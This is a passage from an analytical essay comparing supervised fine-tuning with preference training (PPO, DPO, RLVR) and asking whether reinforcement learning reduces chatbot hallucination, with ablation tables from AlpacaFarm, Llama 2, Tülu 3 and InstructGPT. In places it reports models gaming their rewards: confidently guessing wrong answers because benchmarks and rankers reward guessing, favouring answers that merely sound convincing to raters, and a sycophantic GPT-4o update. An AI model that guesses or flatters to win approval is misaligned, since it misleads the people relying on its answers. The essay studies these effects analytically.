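| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT on answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7% |
| SFT, with the reward model choosing the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

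Supervised fine-tuning raised the base model's Elo rating by 423 points and PPO added another 75, so PPO accounted for 15% of the total gain. In the InstructGPT experiment, PPO's share was roughly half.

The demonstrations explain part of the difference. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that they came from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model with PPO, so LLaMA picked up some effects of preference training during its supervised stage. Text-davinci-003 was also the opponent in the test, and a model that copies its opponent well should win close to half the time.

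PPO's 75 points may also be too many, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and the PPO model's answers averaged 637 characters to the SFT model's 278. The small PPO model did better against text-davinci-003 than ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of the time, probably because Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a similar test with an automatic judge and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

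Training on the preferred answer in each pair made the model worse. This method resembles FeedME, but for FeedME OpenAI used only answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. The better of two answers from a small model may still be poor, so we can't conclude from this result that FeedME hurt text-davinci-002.

### Meta's million comparisons

Meta used far more human judgments for Llama 2-Chat, the open assistant it released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration. Annotators wrote the demonstrations, so this experiment resembles ChatGPT's training more closely than AlpacaFarm did.

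Many of Meta's researchers had preferred supervised training at the start. But when they checked 180 examples, they found the supervised model's answers were often as good as the ones annotators had written. So Meta stopped collecting demonstrations and had annotators compare answers instead.

The team then trained five successive versions with RLHF, collecting new comparisons on the latest models. For most of these versions, it used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on the answers the reward model scored highest. It added PPO near the end.

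According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. The team had not yet used PPO, so this improvement came from human comparisons and supervised updates. The scores may be biased toward Llama 2-Chat because it was trained to do well on them. When GPT-4 was the judge, the final version had a smaller lead, but its win rate was still above 60%. In a separate test, people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, none about coding or reasoning. The result was close to a draw, with Llama 2-Chat winning 36% of the comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing the rest.

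Touvron and colleagues concluded that the superior writing of language models is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They made the familiar point that people judge better than they write, and also argued that the quality of annotators' writing varies a lot, so a model trained on their demonstrations learns from the bad ones too. People agree more when they compare answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores.

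This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test whether spending the same effort on better demonstrations would have worked as well. More rounds of feedback also did not always improve the writing. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data.

In the safety results, an early supervised version wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked, while the final version refused. Meta also compared two versions trained with RLHF, one with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and one without. The first gave fewer very unsafe answers and was about as helpful on ordinary requests. This fits the prediction that preference training helps most with the worst answers, although Meta scored the answers with its own reward models.

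### Unfamiliar requests and less variety

ChatGPT's users were bound to ask for things no contractor had thought of, so Kirk and colleagues tested AlpacaFarm's SFT and PPO models on three sets of instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. One set resembled the training data, another was the standard AlpacaEval set, and the third contained multi-step requests, such as one for a summary of the Cold War, its outcome and its significance today.

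The PPO model did better on all three sets, most clearly on the multi-step requests. The researchers suggest that this may be why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ from the training data. But the SFT model's answers average 278 characters, which puts it at a particular disadvantage when a request has three parts. Some of PPO's apparent skill with unfamiliar requests may simply come from writing longer answers.

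They also trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. PPO again beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news, but performance fell about equally for the two models on news. The evidence that PPO works better on unfamiliar requests therefore comes mostly from the multi-step test.

A small check of GPT-4's judgments against human ones gives another reason for caution. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 picked the PPO model's summary over a human-written one 24% of the time, and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human raters picked each model's summary 30% of the time, so PPO had no advantage in their ratings. With so few articles, the difference between GPT-4 and the human raters could be chance.

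PPO also made the model's outputs less varied. When Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of the same post, the PPO model's were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Someone who wants ten different slogans might notice this, though someone who wants one good summary would not. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further.

Touvron and colleagues found a less worrying pattern in Llama 2-Chat. RLHF made its answers to factual questions more uniform, as users usually want, but left more variety in its answers to creative prompts such as "Write a poem". The two teams studied different tasks, so RLHF may reduce variety more in summaries than in poems.

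### Scores after each stage of training

The most detailed public results come from the Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which scored three sizes of Llama 3.1 after each of three training stages. The first stage was SFT, and the second was DPO on comparisons between answers. A language model, not people, judged which answers were better.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no human preferences. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs, and receives a reward only if its answer passes.

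Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Higher is better on every test.

| Skill and test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval, corrected for length) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
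| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

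Preference training improved chat far more than anything else. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 20 points at every size, while RLVR added at most 1.6. On the other tests, DPO's effect ranged from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 5.9. DPO raised the average over all the tests by only two to four points, so that average understates how much preference training improved chat.

Mathematics scores improved more than we might expect from training on preferences. But the DPO data included about 35,000 prompts from mathematics datasets, where a judge can prefer the answer with the right solution. It also included 65,530 prompts, not used in the SFT stage, that gave precise instructions such as a required format. DPO's gains on these tests therefore come partly from new, targeted data. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors mostly ranked answers to ordinary customer requests, so their rankings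 may have taught the model less mathematics.

Safety scores fell after DPO at all three sizes, which seems to contradict the Llama 2 results. The difference probably comes from the data. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and gave it priority on risky prompts. Lambert and colleagues instead put about 111,000 safety prompts into the SFT stage, which left little room for improvement, and then ran DPO on comparisons that covered many skills at once. After SFT alone, their 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.4 on safety, compared with 76.5 for Meta's finished Llama 3.1 assistant of the same size.

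A supervised model with enough examples of how to respond to dangerous requests can do very well on safety tests, and preference training can undo some of that. This counts against Habryka's view that demonstrations can't control a chatbot well, but tests with fixed prompts can't show how the model would behave when thousands of people try to provoke it.

### Why chat improves more than knowledge

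A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), suggests that preference training often works mainly by changing how likely a model is to use behavior it already has. The DPO formula shows why this would help some skills more than others. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are either good or bad, with good answers earning $\Delta$ more reward. If the model gives a good answer with probability $p$ before training, the ideal trained policy gives one with probability $p'$, where

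$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ again sets the penalty for drifting. Suppose $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is 4. Training then raises a model's rate of writing good letters from 30% to 63%. But if the model names the right author of an obscure book once in 1,000 attempts, training raises that to only about four in 1,000. Most people would notice that the letters had improved, but not that the model named the right author slightly more often.

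This fits the PopQA scores, which stayed flat or fell, and the MATH scores, since a model that sometimes solves a problem can learn to do so more often. But it doesn't explain why DPO lowered the largest model's MATH score by 3.5 points. RLVR then raised the score by 7.4 points, so the model evidently had an ability that DPO had not brought out.

SFT and preference training can also fix different faults. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether models give advice that sounds warm but overlooks the person's goal. On one set of prompts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 made this mistake 52.3% of the time as a base model, 52.3% after SFT and 13.8% after DPO. On another set, SFT produced most of the improvement, apparently because the base model had been continuing the text instead of giving advice.

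A rejected answer can show a model what is wrong with advice that is merely kind, which demonstrations of good advice don't necessarily do. The result also contrasts with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. Preference training can make a model more or less focused on the user's real goal, depending on which answers the judges choose. But the result covers only one model and one small part of giving advice.

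### What newer open models use it for

Recent open recipes still include preference training, though developers now use it for narrower purposes. *Olmo 3* keeps all three of Tülu 3's stages for both its ordinary assistant and its reasoning model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, for the earlier OLMo 2, RLVR after SFT and DPO improved results at both of the sizes it compared.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that begins with SFT, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, and ends with RLHF. The developers use RLHF to improve open-ended answers, which no program can check. They credit SFT with bringing out much of the model's capability and say it sets the floor for the later stages.

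*Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes an even narrower use of preference training. After SFT, the models tended to get stuck repeating themselves. The developers fixed this with preference training that targets individual tokens, then used RLVR for mathematics, code, Arabic grammar and other checkable tasks. The models' repetition after SFT alone weakens Christiano's argument that a lack of reinforcement learning could not explain Sydney's similar repetition.

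These recipes fit Lambert's view that preference training mostly affects style. But most requests in the InstructGPT experiment were open-ended, so preference training could still make a large difference to users even if it mainly improves answers to that kind of request.

### Does the chat improvement survive closer scrutiny?

We can put the size of preference training's contribution on one scale by converting win rates to Elo points.

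| Model | Source of demonstrations | Preference method | Judge | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | Contractors | PPO | People | 176 |
| AlpacaFarm's LLaMA, 7 billion | text-davinci-003 | PPO | People | 75 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | People and chatbots | DPO | GPT-4, corrected for length | 221 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | People and chatbots | DPO | GPT-4, corrected for length | 176 |
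| Tülu 3, 405 billion | People and chatbots | DPO | GPT-4, corrected for length | 143 |

The figures for InstructGPT and the middle Tülu 3 model match exactly by coincidence, since the prompts and judges were different. For AlpacaFarm and Tülu 3, we also have to infer the gain from each version's results against a common opponent. When we checked this method on InstructGPT's data, it was off by about 100 points. Still, every figure is well above zero, and none supports the strong claim that preference training adds almost nothing to SFT.

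The Tülu 3 results are the best evidence that the gain is more than a bias toward long answers, because AlpacaEval's correction already removes the estimated effect of length. They don't contradict Singhal and colleagues' finding that rewarding length alone could match ordinary PPO, because that study used much smaller models and older reward models, which may have learned little besides length.

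A length correction doesn't remove the judge's other biases, which may include favoring friendly openings or neat lists. A language model chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3's training data, and its preferences may resemble those of the GPT-4 judge.

High chat scores can also come with worse performance elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues tested Nemotron, which Nvidia made by further fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant. Its length-corrected win rate was 66.1%, nearly double the original's 33.4%, but it scored lower on following precise instructions (79.9 against 88.0) and on safety (69.0 against 76.5).

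### Better demonstrations narrow the gap but don't close it

If SFT falls short only because of poor data, preference training should add little once the demonstrations are better. In AlpacaFarm, more demonstrations of the same kind did not help. The model trained on 52,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than the one trained on 10,000, though the difference could be chance.

Llama 2's developers got notably better results from supervised fine-tuning when they replaced millions of examples from other sources with a few thousand higher-quality ones from their own annotators. They still found RLHF highly effective after that. Tülu 3's developers used a much larger supervised mixture, which included answers from strong chatbots, and refined it over several rounds. DPO still added at least 143 points in chat.

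Across the three Tülu 3 models, the gain in chat score from DPO shrank as model size increased. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score after SFT and gained the most, while the 405-billion-parameter model had the highest and gained the least. This suggests that preference training adds less when a model is already better at chat. But the three models differ mainly in size, so we don't know whether better demonstrations would have had the same effect.

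None of these teams spent equal amounts on demonstrations and comparisons, either. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare answers to 10,000 instructions. Skilled writers would probably have charged far more to write 10,000 good answers.

### PPO and DPO do about equally well

Dubois and colleagues also trained LLaMA with PPO and DPO on preferences simulated by language models, which imitated the crowdworkers' judgments, including their noise. Both versions won 46.8% of their comparisons with text-davinci-003. PPO's separate reward model and reinforcement learning made no difference in this test.

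The gap of 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues found was between online and offline versions of DPO, so it shows the value of fresh answers, not of PPO. PPO also trains on fresh answers, while standard DPO uses a fixed set. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that DPO needs less computing and engineering than PPO.

Developers can get part of the benefit without PPO. The Tülu 3 team chose DPO because it was simpler and used less compute, but built many of its comparisons from answers its own SFT model had generated. Meta did something similar by collecting new comparisons every week, and caught up with ChatGPT using rejection sampling.

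In AlpacaFarm, rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the answers a reward model scores highest, raised the win rate only from 44.3% to 45.7%. The method worked better for Meta, which had more than a hundred times as many comparisons, a much larger model and several rounds of fresh data. Any of these could explain the difference.

OpenAI could therefore probably have made a similar product without PPO, but it would still have needed people to judge the model's answers.

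### How far the newer results apply to ChatGPT

The most important difference is the source of the demonstrations. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote many of the mathematics solutions, Claude wrote Python programs, and 100,000 prompts came from real conversations with GPT-4. All of these models had been through preference training, so the measured gain from DPO excludes whatever the SFT model had already copied from them. The newer results may therefore understate how much preference training contributed to the original ChatGPT.

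The training data of newer base models also includes text by and about chatbots. Llama 3.1 came out 20 months after ChatGPT, when a great many of ChatGPT's answers were already online. A base model trained on these answers should need fewer demonstrations to behave like an assistant. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, before those answers existed, so both SFT and RLHF may have contributed more to its behavior.

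The supervised stage has also grown. Rufus-Air's covers 27 billion tokens of answers, nearly 50,000 times as much text as InstructGPT's demonstrations. When Rufus-Air's developers say that SFT brings out much of the model's capability, they are describing training on far more text than OpenAI's contractors could write by hand.

Language models have also replaced many of the human judges, which can affect the results. When Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA with PPO on GPT-4's preferences, people preferred its answers to text-davinci-003's 50% of the time, compared with 55% after training on human preferences. A stronger or better-prompted judge might close that gap, but AI judgments are not a perfect substitute for the human judgments OpenAI used.

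We also shouldn't credit RLHF with the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this training came after DPO and greatly improved the model's mathematics but had almost no effect on its chat. That result tells us little about ChatGPT, whose reward came from human rankings.

Finally, almost all of these models went through the training stages in the same order. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences, because one alone can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages. SFT comes first in all five, since the later stages need a model that already answers in the right format. The newer results therefore can't show what preference training could have done on its own.

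## Whether reinforcement learning reduces hallucination

Later ablations show that judges prefer answers from preference-trained models, but better demonstrations might achieve some of the same improvement. In April 2023, Schulman argued that demonstrations cannot teach a model to answer only when it knows the answer, and may teach it to make things up. If so, RLHF could have given ChatGPT an ability that supervised fine-tuning could not. Schulman also suspected that ChatGPT became popular partly because it made things up slightly less than earlier models.

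### How a correct answer can teach guessing

Schulman made his case in a talk called "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT", which The Decoder reported. His argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a model a store of facts. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use these facts and adds few new ones.
2. Suppose a contractor writes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to give answers that it knows.
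3. Suppose the contractor also asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and writes "Solo". If the model doesn't have this fact, it learns to name a film without knowing which one is right.
4. The contractor can't see which facts the model has, and so can't leave out the questions that teach guessing.
5. Models can often estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can teach the model to use that estimate.

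Demonstrations can also teach the model to withhold a fact it has, as when a contractor answers the Star Wars question with "I don't know."

Schulman still wanted demonstrations of how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model when to do these things. This helps explain why about 30 demonstrations were enough to stop ChatGPT from claiming to have sent emails. ChatGPT could never send an email, so the right reply was always the same. But whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a factual question depends on both the question and the model.

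### Three kinds of request

Goldberg expanded on the argument in his essay the same month. He thought it applied to only one of three kinds of request:

| Request | Example | Source of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text-grounded | Summarize this article | The text in the prompt |
| Knowledge-seeking | What are common causes of flu? | The model's own knowledge |
| Creative | Write a story | The model's invention |

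Goldberg wrote that developers "must use RL" for knowledge-seeking requests. A model trained to copy an answer it doesn't know may only memorize that answer, which does little good, or it may learn more generally to make things up. Under reinforcement learning, a few guesses will succeed, but most will be wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on what it knows.

About 12% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data were open questions of this kind. Hallucination probably affects more requests than that, because a letter to a landlord can also contain an invented law.

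One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does, so it might teach the model the fact about *Solo* rather than a habit of guessing.

Goldberg also predicted that open models trained to copy ChatGPT would make up facts, because their knowledge differs from ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. LLaMA got worse at factual questions after training on varied ChatGPT conversations, but better after training on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, even though it presumably hadn't known many of those answers.

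### When a guess pays

Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on the reward. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

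$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A model that is 40% confident the film was called *Solo* would lose 1.4 points on average by answering. If $c$ is 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", so the model should always guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI field has mostly set $c$ to 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

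Their remedy is to tell the model in each test question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is $t$, a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the rule above solved for $c$. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of reward models, which matters more here because a reward model trained ChatGPT directly. Human rankings are a poor way to set the penalty $c$. If contractors always rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, their rankings fit both a penalty of 0.1, which makes guessing worthwhile above 9% confidence, and a penalty of 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. Schulman acknowledged in his talk that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no good signal of how much better.

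Contractors also miss mistakes. Suppose they catch a wrong answer with probability $d$ and otherwise reward it as if it were correct. Answering then pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d(1+c)}$$

When $c$ is 3, the threshold is 75% if contractors catch every mistake and 50% if they catch half. If they catch a quarter or fewer, always guessing maximizes expected reward. Schulman said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". In the abstract of a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), he warned that RLHF replaces the real goal with a series of stand-ins, and that each one can move the model further from what developers want.

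Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce hallucination if it penalizes mistakes heavily enough and the people or programs giving the reward can spot them. Schulman's argument doesn't show that ChatGPT's training met either condition.

### The supervised InstructGPT made up less

When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, labelers recorded whether answers contained invented information. They did this for closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. This looks like a success for RLHF until we include the supervised model, as OpenAI did in its announcement:

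| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information in closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The announcement gives a lower hallucination rate for InstructGPT than the paper does, without explaining why. By either figure, training on demonstrations had removed most of the invented information, and the model trained with PPO produced more than twice as much of it as the SFT model.

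A commenter on Goldberg's essay cited this result as a reason to doubt the whole argument. Another replied that the figures combine three model sizes, and that the paper's appendix shows the SFT model doing better only at 175 billion parameters, by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with SFT's overall lead of 9.4 points. If the three sizes counted equally, a lead at 175 billion parameters alone would have to be at least 28 points to produce it.

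But closed-domain tasks are a poor test of Schulman's argument, because the model doesn't need to know anything that isn't in the prompt. Goldberg calls these text-grounded requests, and he considered supervised training very effective for them. These tasks (summarization, questions about a given text and extraction) also made up only 8.7% of customers' prompts.

The SFT model may have invented less because it wrote less. If each sentence had a 4% chance of containing an invented detail, a two-sentence summary would have a 7.8% chance of containing at least one, and a five-sentence summary would have an 18% chance. Contractors also put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking answers for training, so they may have preferred a full summary with one invented detail to a short, accurate one.

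### PPO did much better on popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA gives the opposite result. Its 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite common false answers. Ouyang and colleagues used specially trained models to grade whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models. Each prompt began with six sample questions and answers. The prompts for the last two rows also instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

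| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Truthful and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Truthful, told to be certain | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| Truthful and informative, told to be certain | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

Without the extra instruction, SFT nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all the additional truthful answers were uninformative. PPO raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 27.1% to 75.2%. With the instruction, the SFT model gave truthful but uninformative answers to about 65% of the questions, compared with 36% for the PPO model. We would expect this if demonstrations had taught the model how to avoid a question but not when to avoid one.

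The size of the improvement is less certain. In a separate evaluation with human graders, Ouyang and colleagues described PPO's gains over GPT-3 as small but significant. The smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The extra instruction also made the large PPO-ptx model less truthful, for no obvious reason.

TruthfulQA also doesn't quite test Schulman's argument. A large model was probably trained on both the myth about coughing and its correction, so it has to choose between them rather than detect that it lacks a fact. A contractor can teach this choice by ranking the correction higher. Kalai and colleagues count both RLHF and DPO among the methods that reduce misconceptions, which suggests that preference training reduces them even without reinforcement learning.

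InstructGPT also hedged when it didn't need to and failed to question false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered the theories of unnamed experts. They chose these prompts to illustrate the model's faults. They suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility when ranking answers, and that it accepted false premises because few of the training prompts contained any.

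### Training a model on facts it doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested Schulman's conjecture more directly, using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and simple factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

To find out which questions the model could answer, the researchers asked it each one with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. With each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for 170 answers per question. They classed 36% of the questions as unknown because none of the answers was right, and 24% as well known because the most likely answer was right with all ten sets.

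They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of question, always with the correct answers. The table shows how accurately two of these copies answered new questions when training stopped at its best point and after 50 passes through the data.

| Training questions | Well-known test questions: best point → 50 passes | All test questions: best point → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
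| Only unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

After enough training on correct answers that were new to it, the model got 44% of the well-known test questions wrong. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming an organization's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

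But the model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes, removing the unknown questions from a mixed dataset hardly changed the results.

OpenAI trained its SFT model for 16 passes over the data but started PPO from a model trained for only two. Some of the PPO model's lead on TruthfulQA may therefore come from shorter supervised training. The models and data in the two studies are too different to estimate how much.

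### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy didn't fall.

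They then tested whether Schulman's explanation was right. If training on unknown answers teaches a general habit of guessing, it shouldn't matter what the new facts are about. So they invented places and gave some realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning the locations of the realistically named places made the models forget facts about real cities, and they forgot more as the number of new facts grew. Even a million new facts about the places with random codes caused almost no forgetting.

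Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the new facts mainly interfere with similar ones the model already has. This is good evidence against Schulman's explanation of why models lose familiar facts. But both studies measured how often a model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Schulman was at least as concerned with models guessing at answers they never knew, which this experiment didn't measure. A model could also learn to guess only when it sees a strange code, which wouldn't make its answers about Milan any worse.

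The forgetting also has a supervised remedy. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts, kept a fixed copy of it, and then penalized further training for drifting from that copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{drift}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{drift}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. PPO has a similar penalty for drifting from the SFT model, so part of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may come from a penalty that developers can also add to supervised training.

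The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on familiar facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with normal fine-tuning and 1.7 points with the penalty. A language model rated the answers slightly better with the penalty.

### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

Schulman's remedy relies on the model's estimate of whether it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts comparing GPT-4's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning the two matched closely, so answers to which the model gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. They matched much less closely afterwards.

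This doesn't mean that GPT-4 made up more. Suppose a base model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. If it picks its answers at random in those proportions, it will be right

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

of the time. A model that earns a point for each correct answer should always pick A, which is right 60% of the time. Training would therefore push A's probability toward 100%, making the model more accurate while its probabilities became misleading.

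Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, even a well-calibrated base model must hallucinate some facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The loss of calibration could still make abstaining harder. If training pushes the preferred answer's probability toward 100% whether it started at 60% or 99%, a developer can no longer use that probability to decide when the chatbot should say "I don't know". The model might still be able to express uncertainty in words, but these charts don't measure that.

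### Demonstrations of "I don't know"

Goldberg thought supervised training couldn't teach a model when to abstain, because developers don't know what the model knows. But they can find out by testing it, as Gekhman and colleagues did. In their training set, the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, so they replaced those answers with "I don't know". The table shows results for all test questions, calculated from the share the model answered and its accuracy on those, at the best stopping point in training.

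| Training answer for unknown questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The new answers cut the number of mistakes by more than half, but also lost about 7 correct answers per 100 questions. The cautious model therefore scores better only if the penalty for each mistake is more than about 0.2 points. It also avoided the harm from long training. After 50 passes, 61.8% of the answers it gave were still correct.

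That is below the 75% needed when a mistake loses 3 points, so this model would still answer too often for some purposes. Goldberg's reward would let a developer raise the threshold by increasing $c$. A developer using demonstrations could try writing "I don't know" for questions the model gets right only occasionally, though Gekhman and colleagues did not test this.

The training in this experiment is supervised, with no reward model, human rankings or reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the demonstrations depend on checking the model's own answers, so the method could count as reinforcement learning under Goldberg's broad definition. It certainly involves more than asking contractors to write good answers without looking at what the model does. The "I don't know" labels may also become outdated as the model changes, and developers would then have to test it again, whereas reinforcement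 learning tests the model throughout training.

Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million attempts to sort questions by what a model knew, which was feasible only because a program can check a short answer such as "France". They left longer answers to future work. Schulman described the same difficulty with checking long answers in reinforcement learning, because ChatGPT's long answers usually mix true and false statements, and 100 lines of code may contain a mistake in only one line.

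Developers have nonetheless adopted part of the idea. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta aligned the instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining.

Goldberg's proposal for cheaper reinforcement learning has much the same requirements. The model would write an answer, and a second model would compare it with one written by a person and reward a match. Neither this method nor the "I don't know" demonstrations would use human preferences. The strongest argument for using reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination therefore supports checking the model's answers against the truth. OpenAI's contractors could do this only when they knew the facts or had time to look them up.
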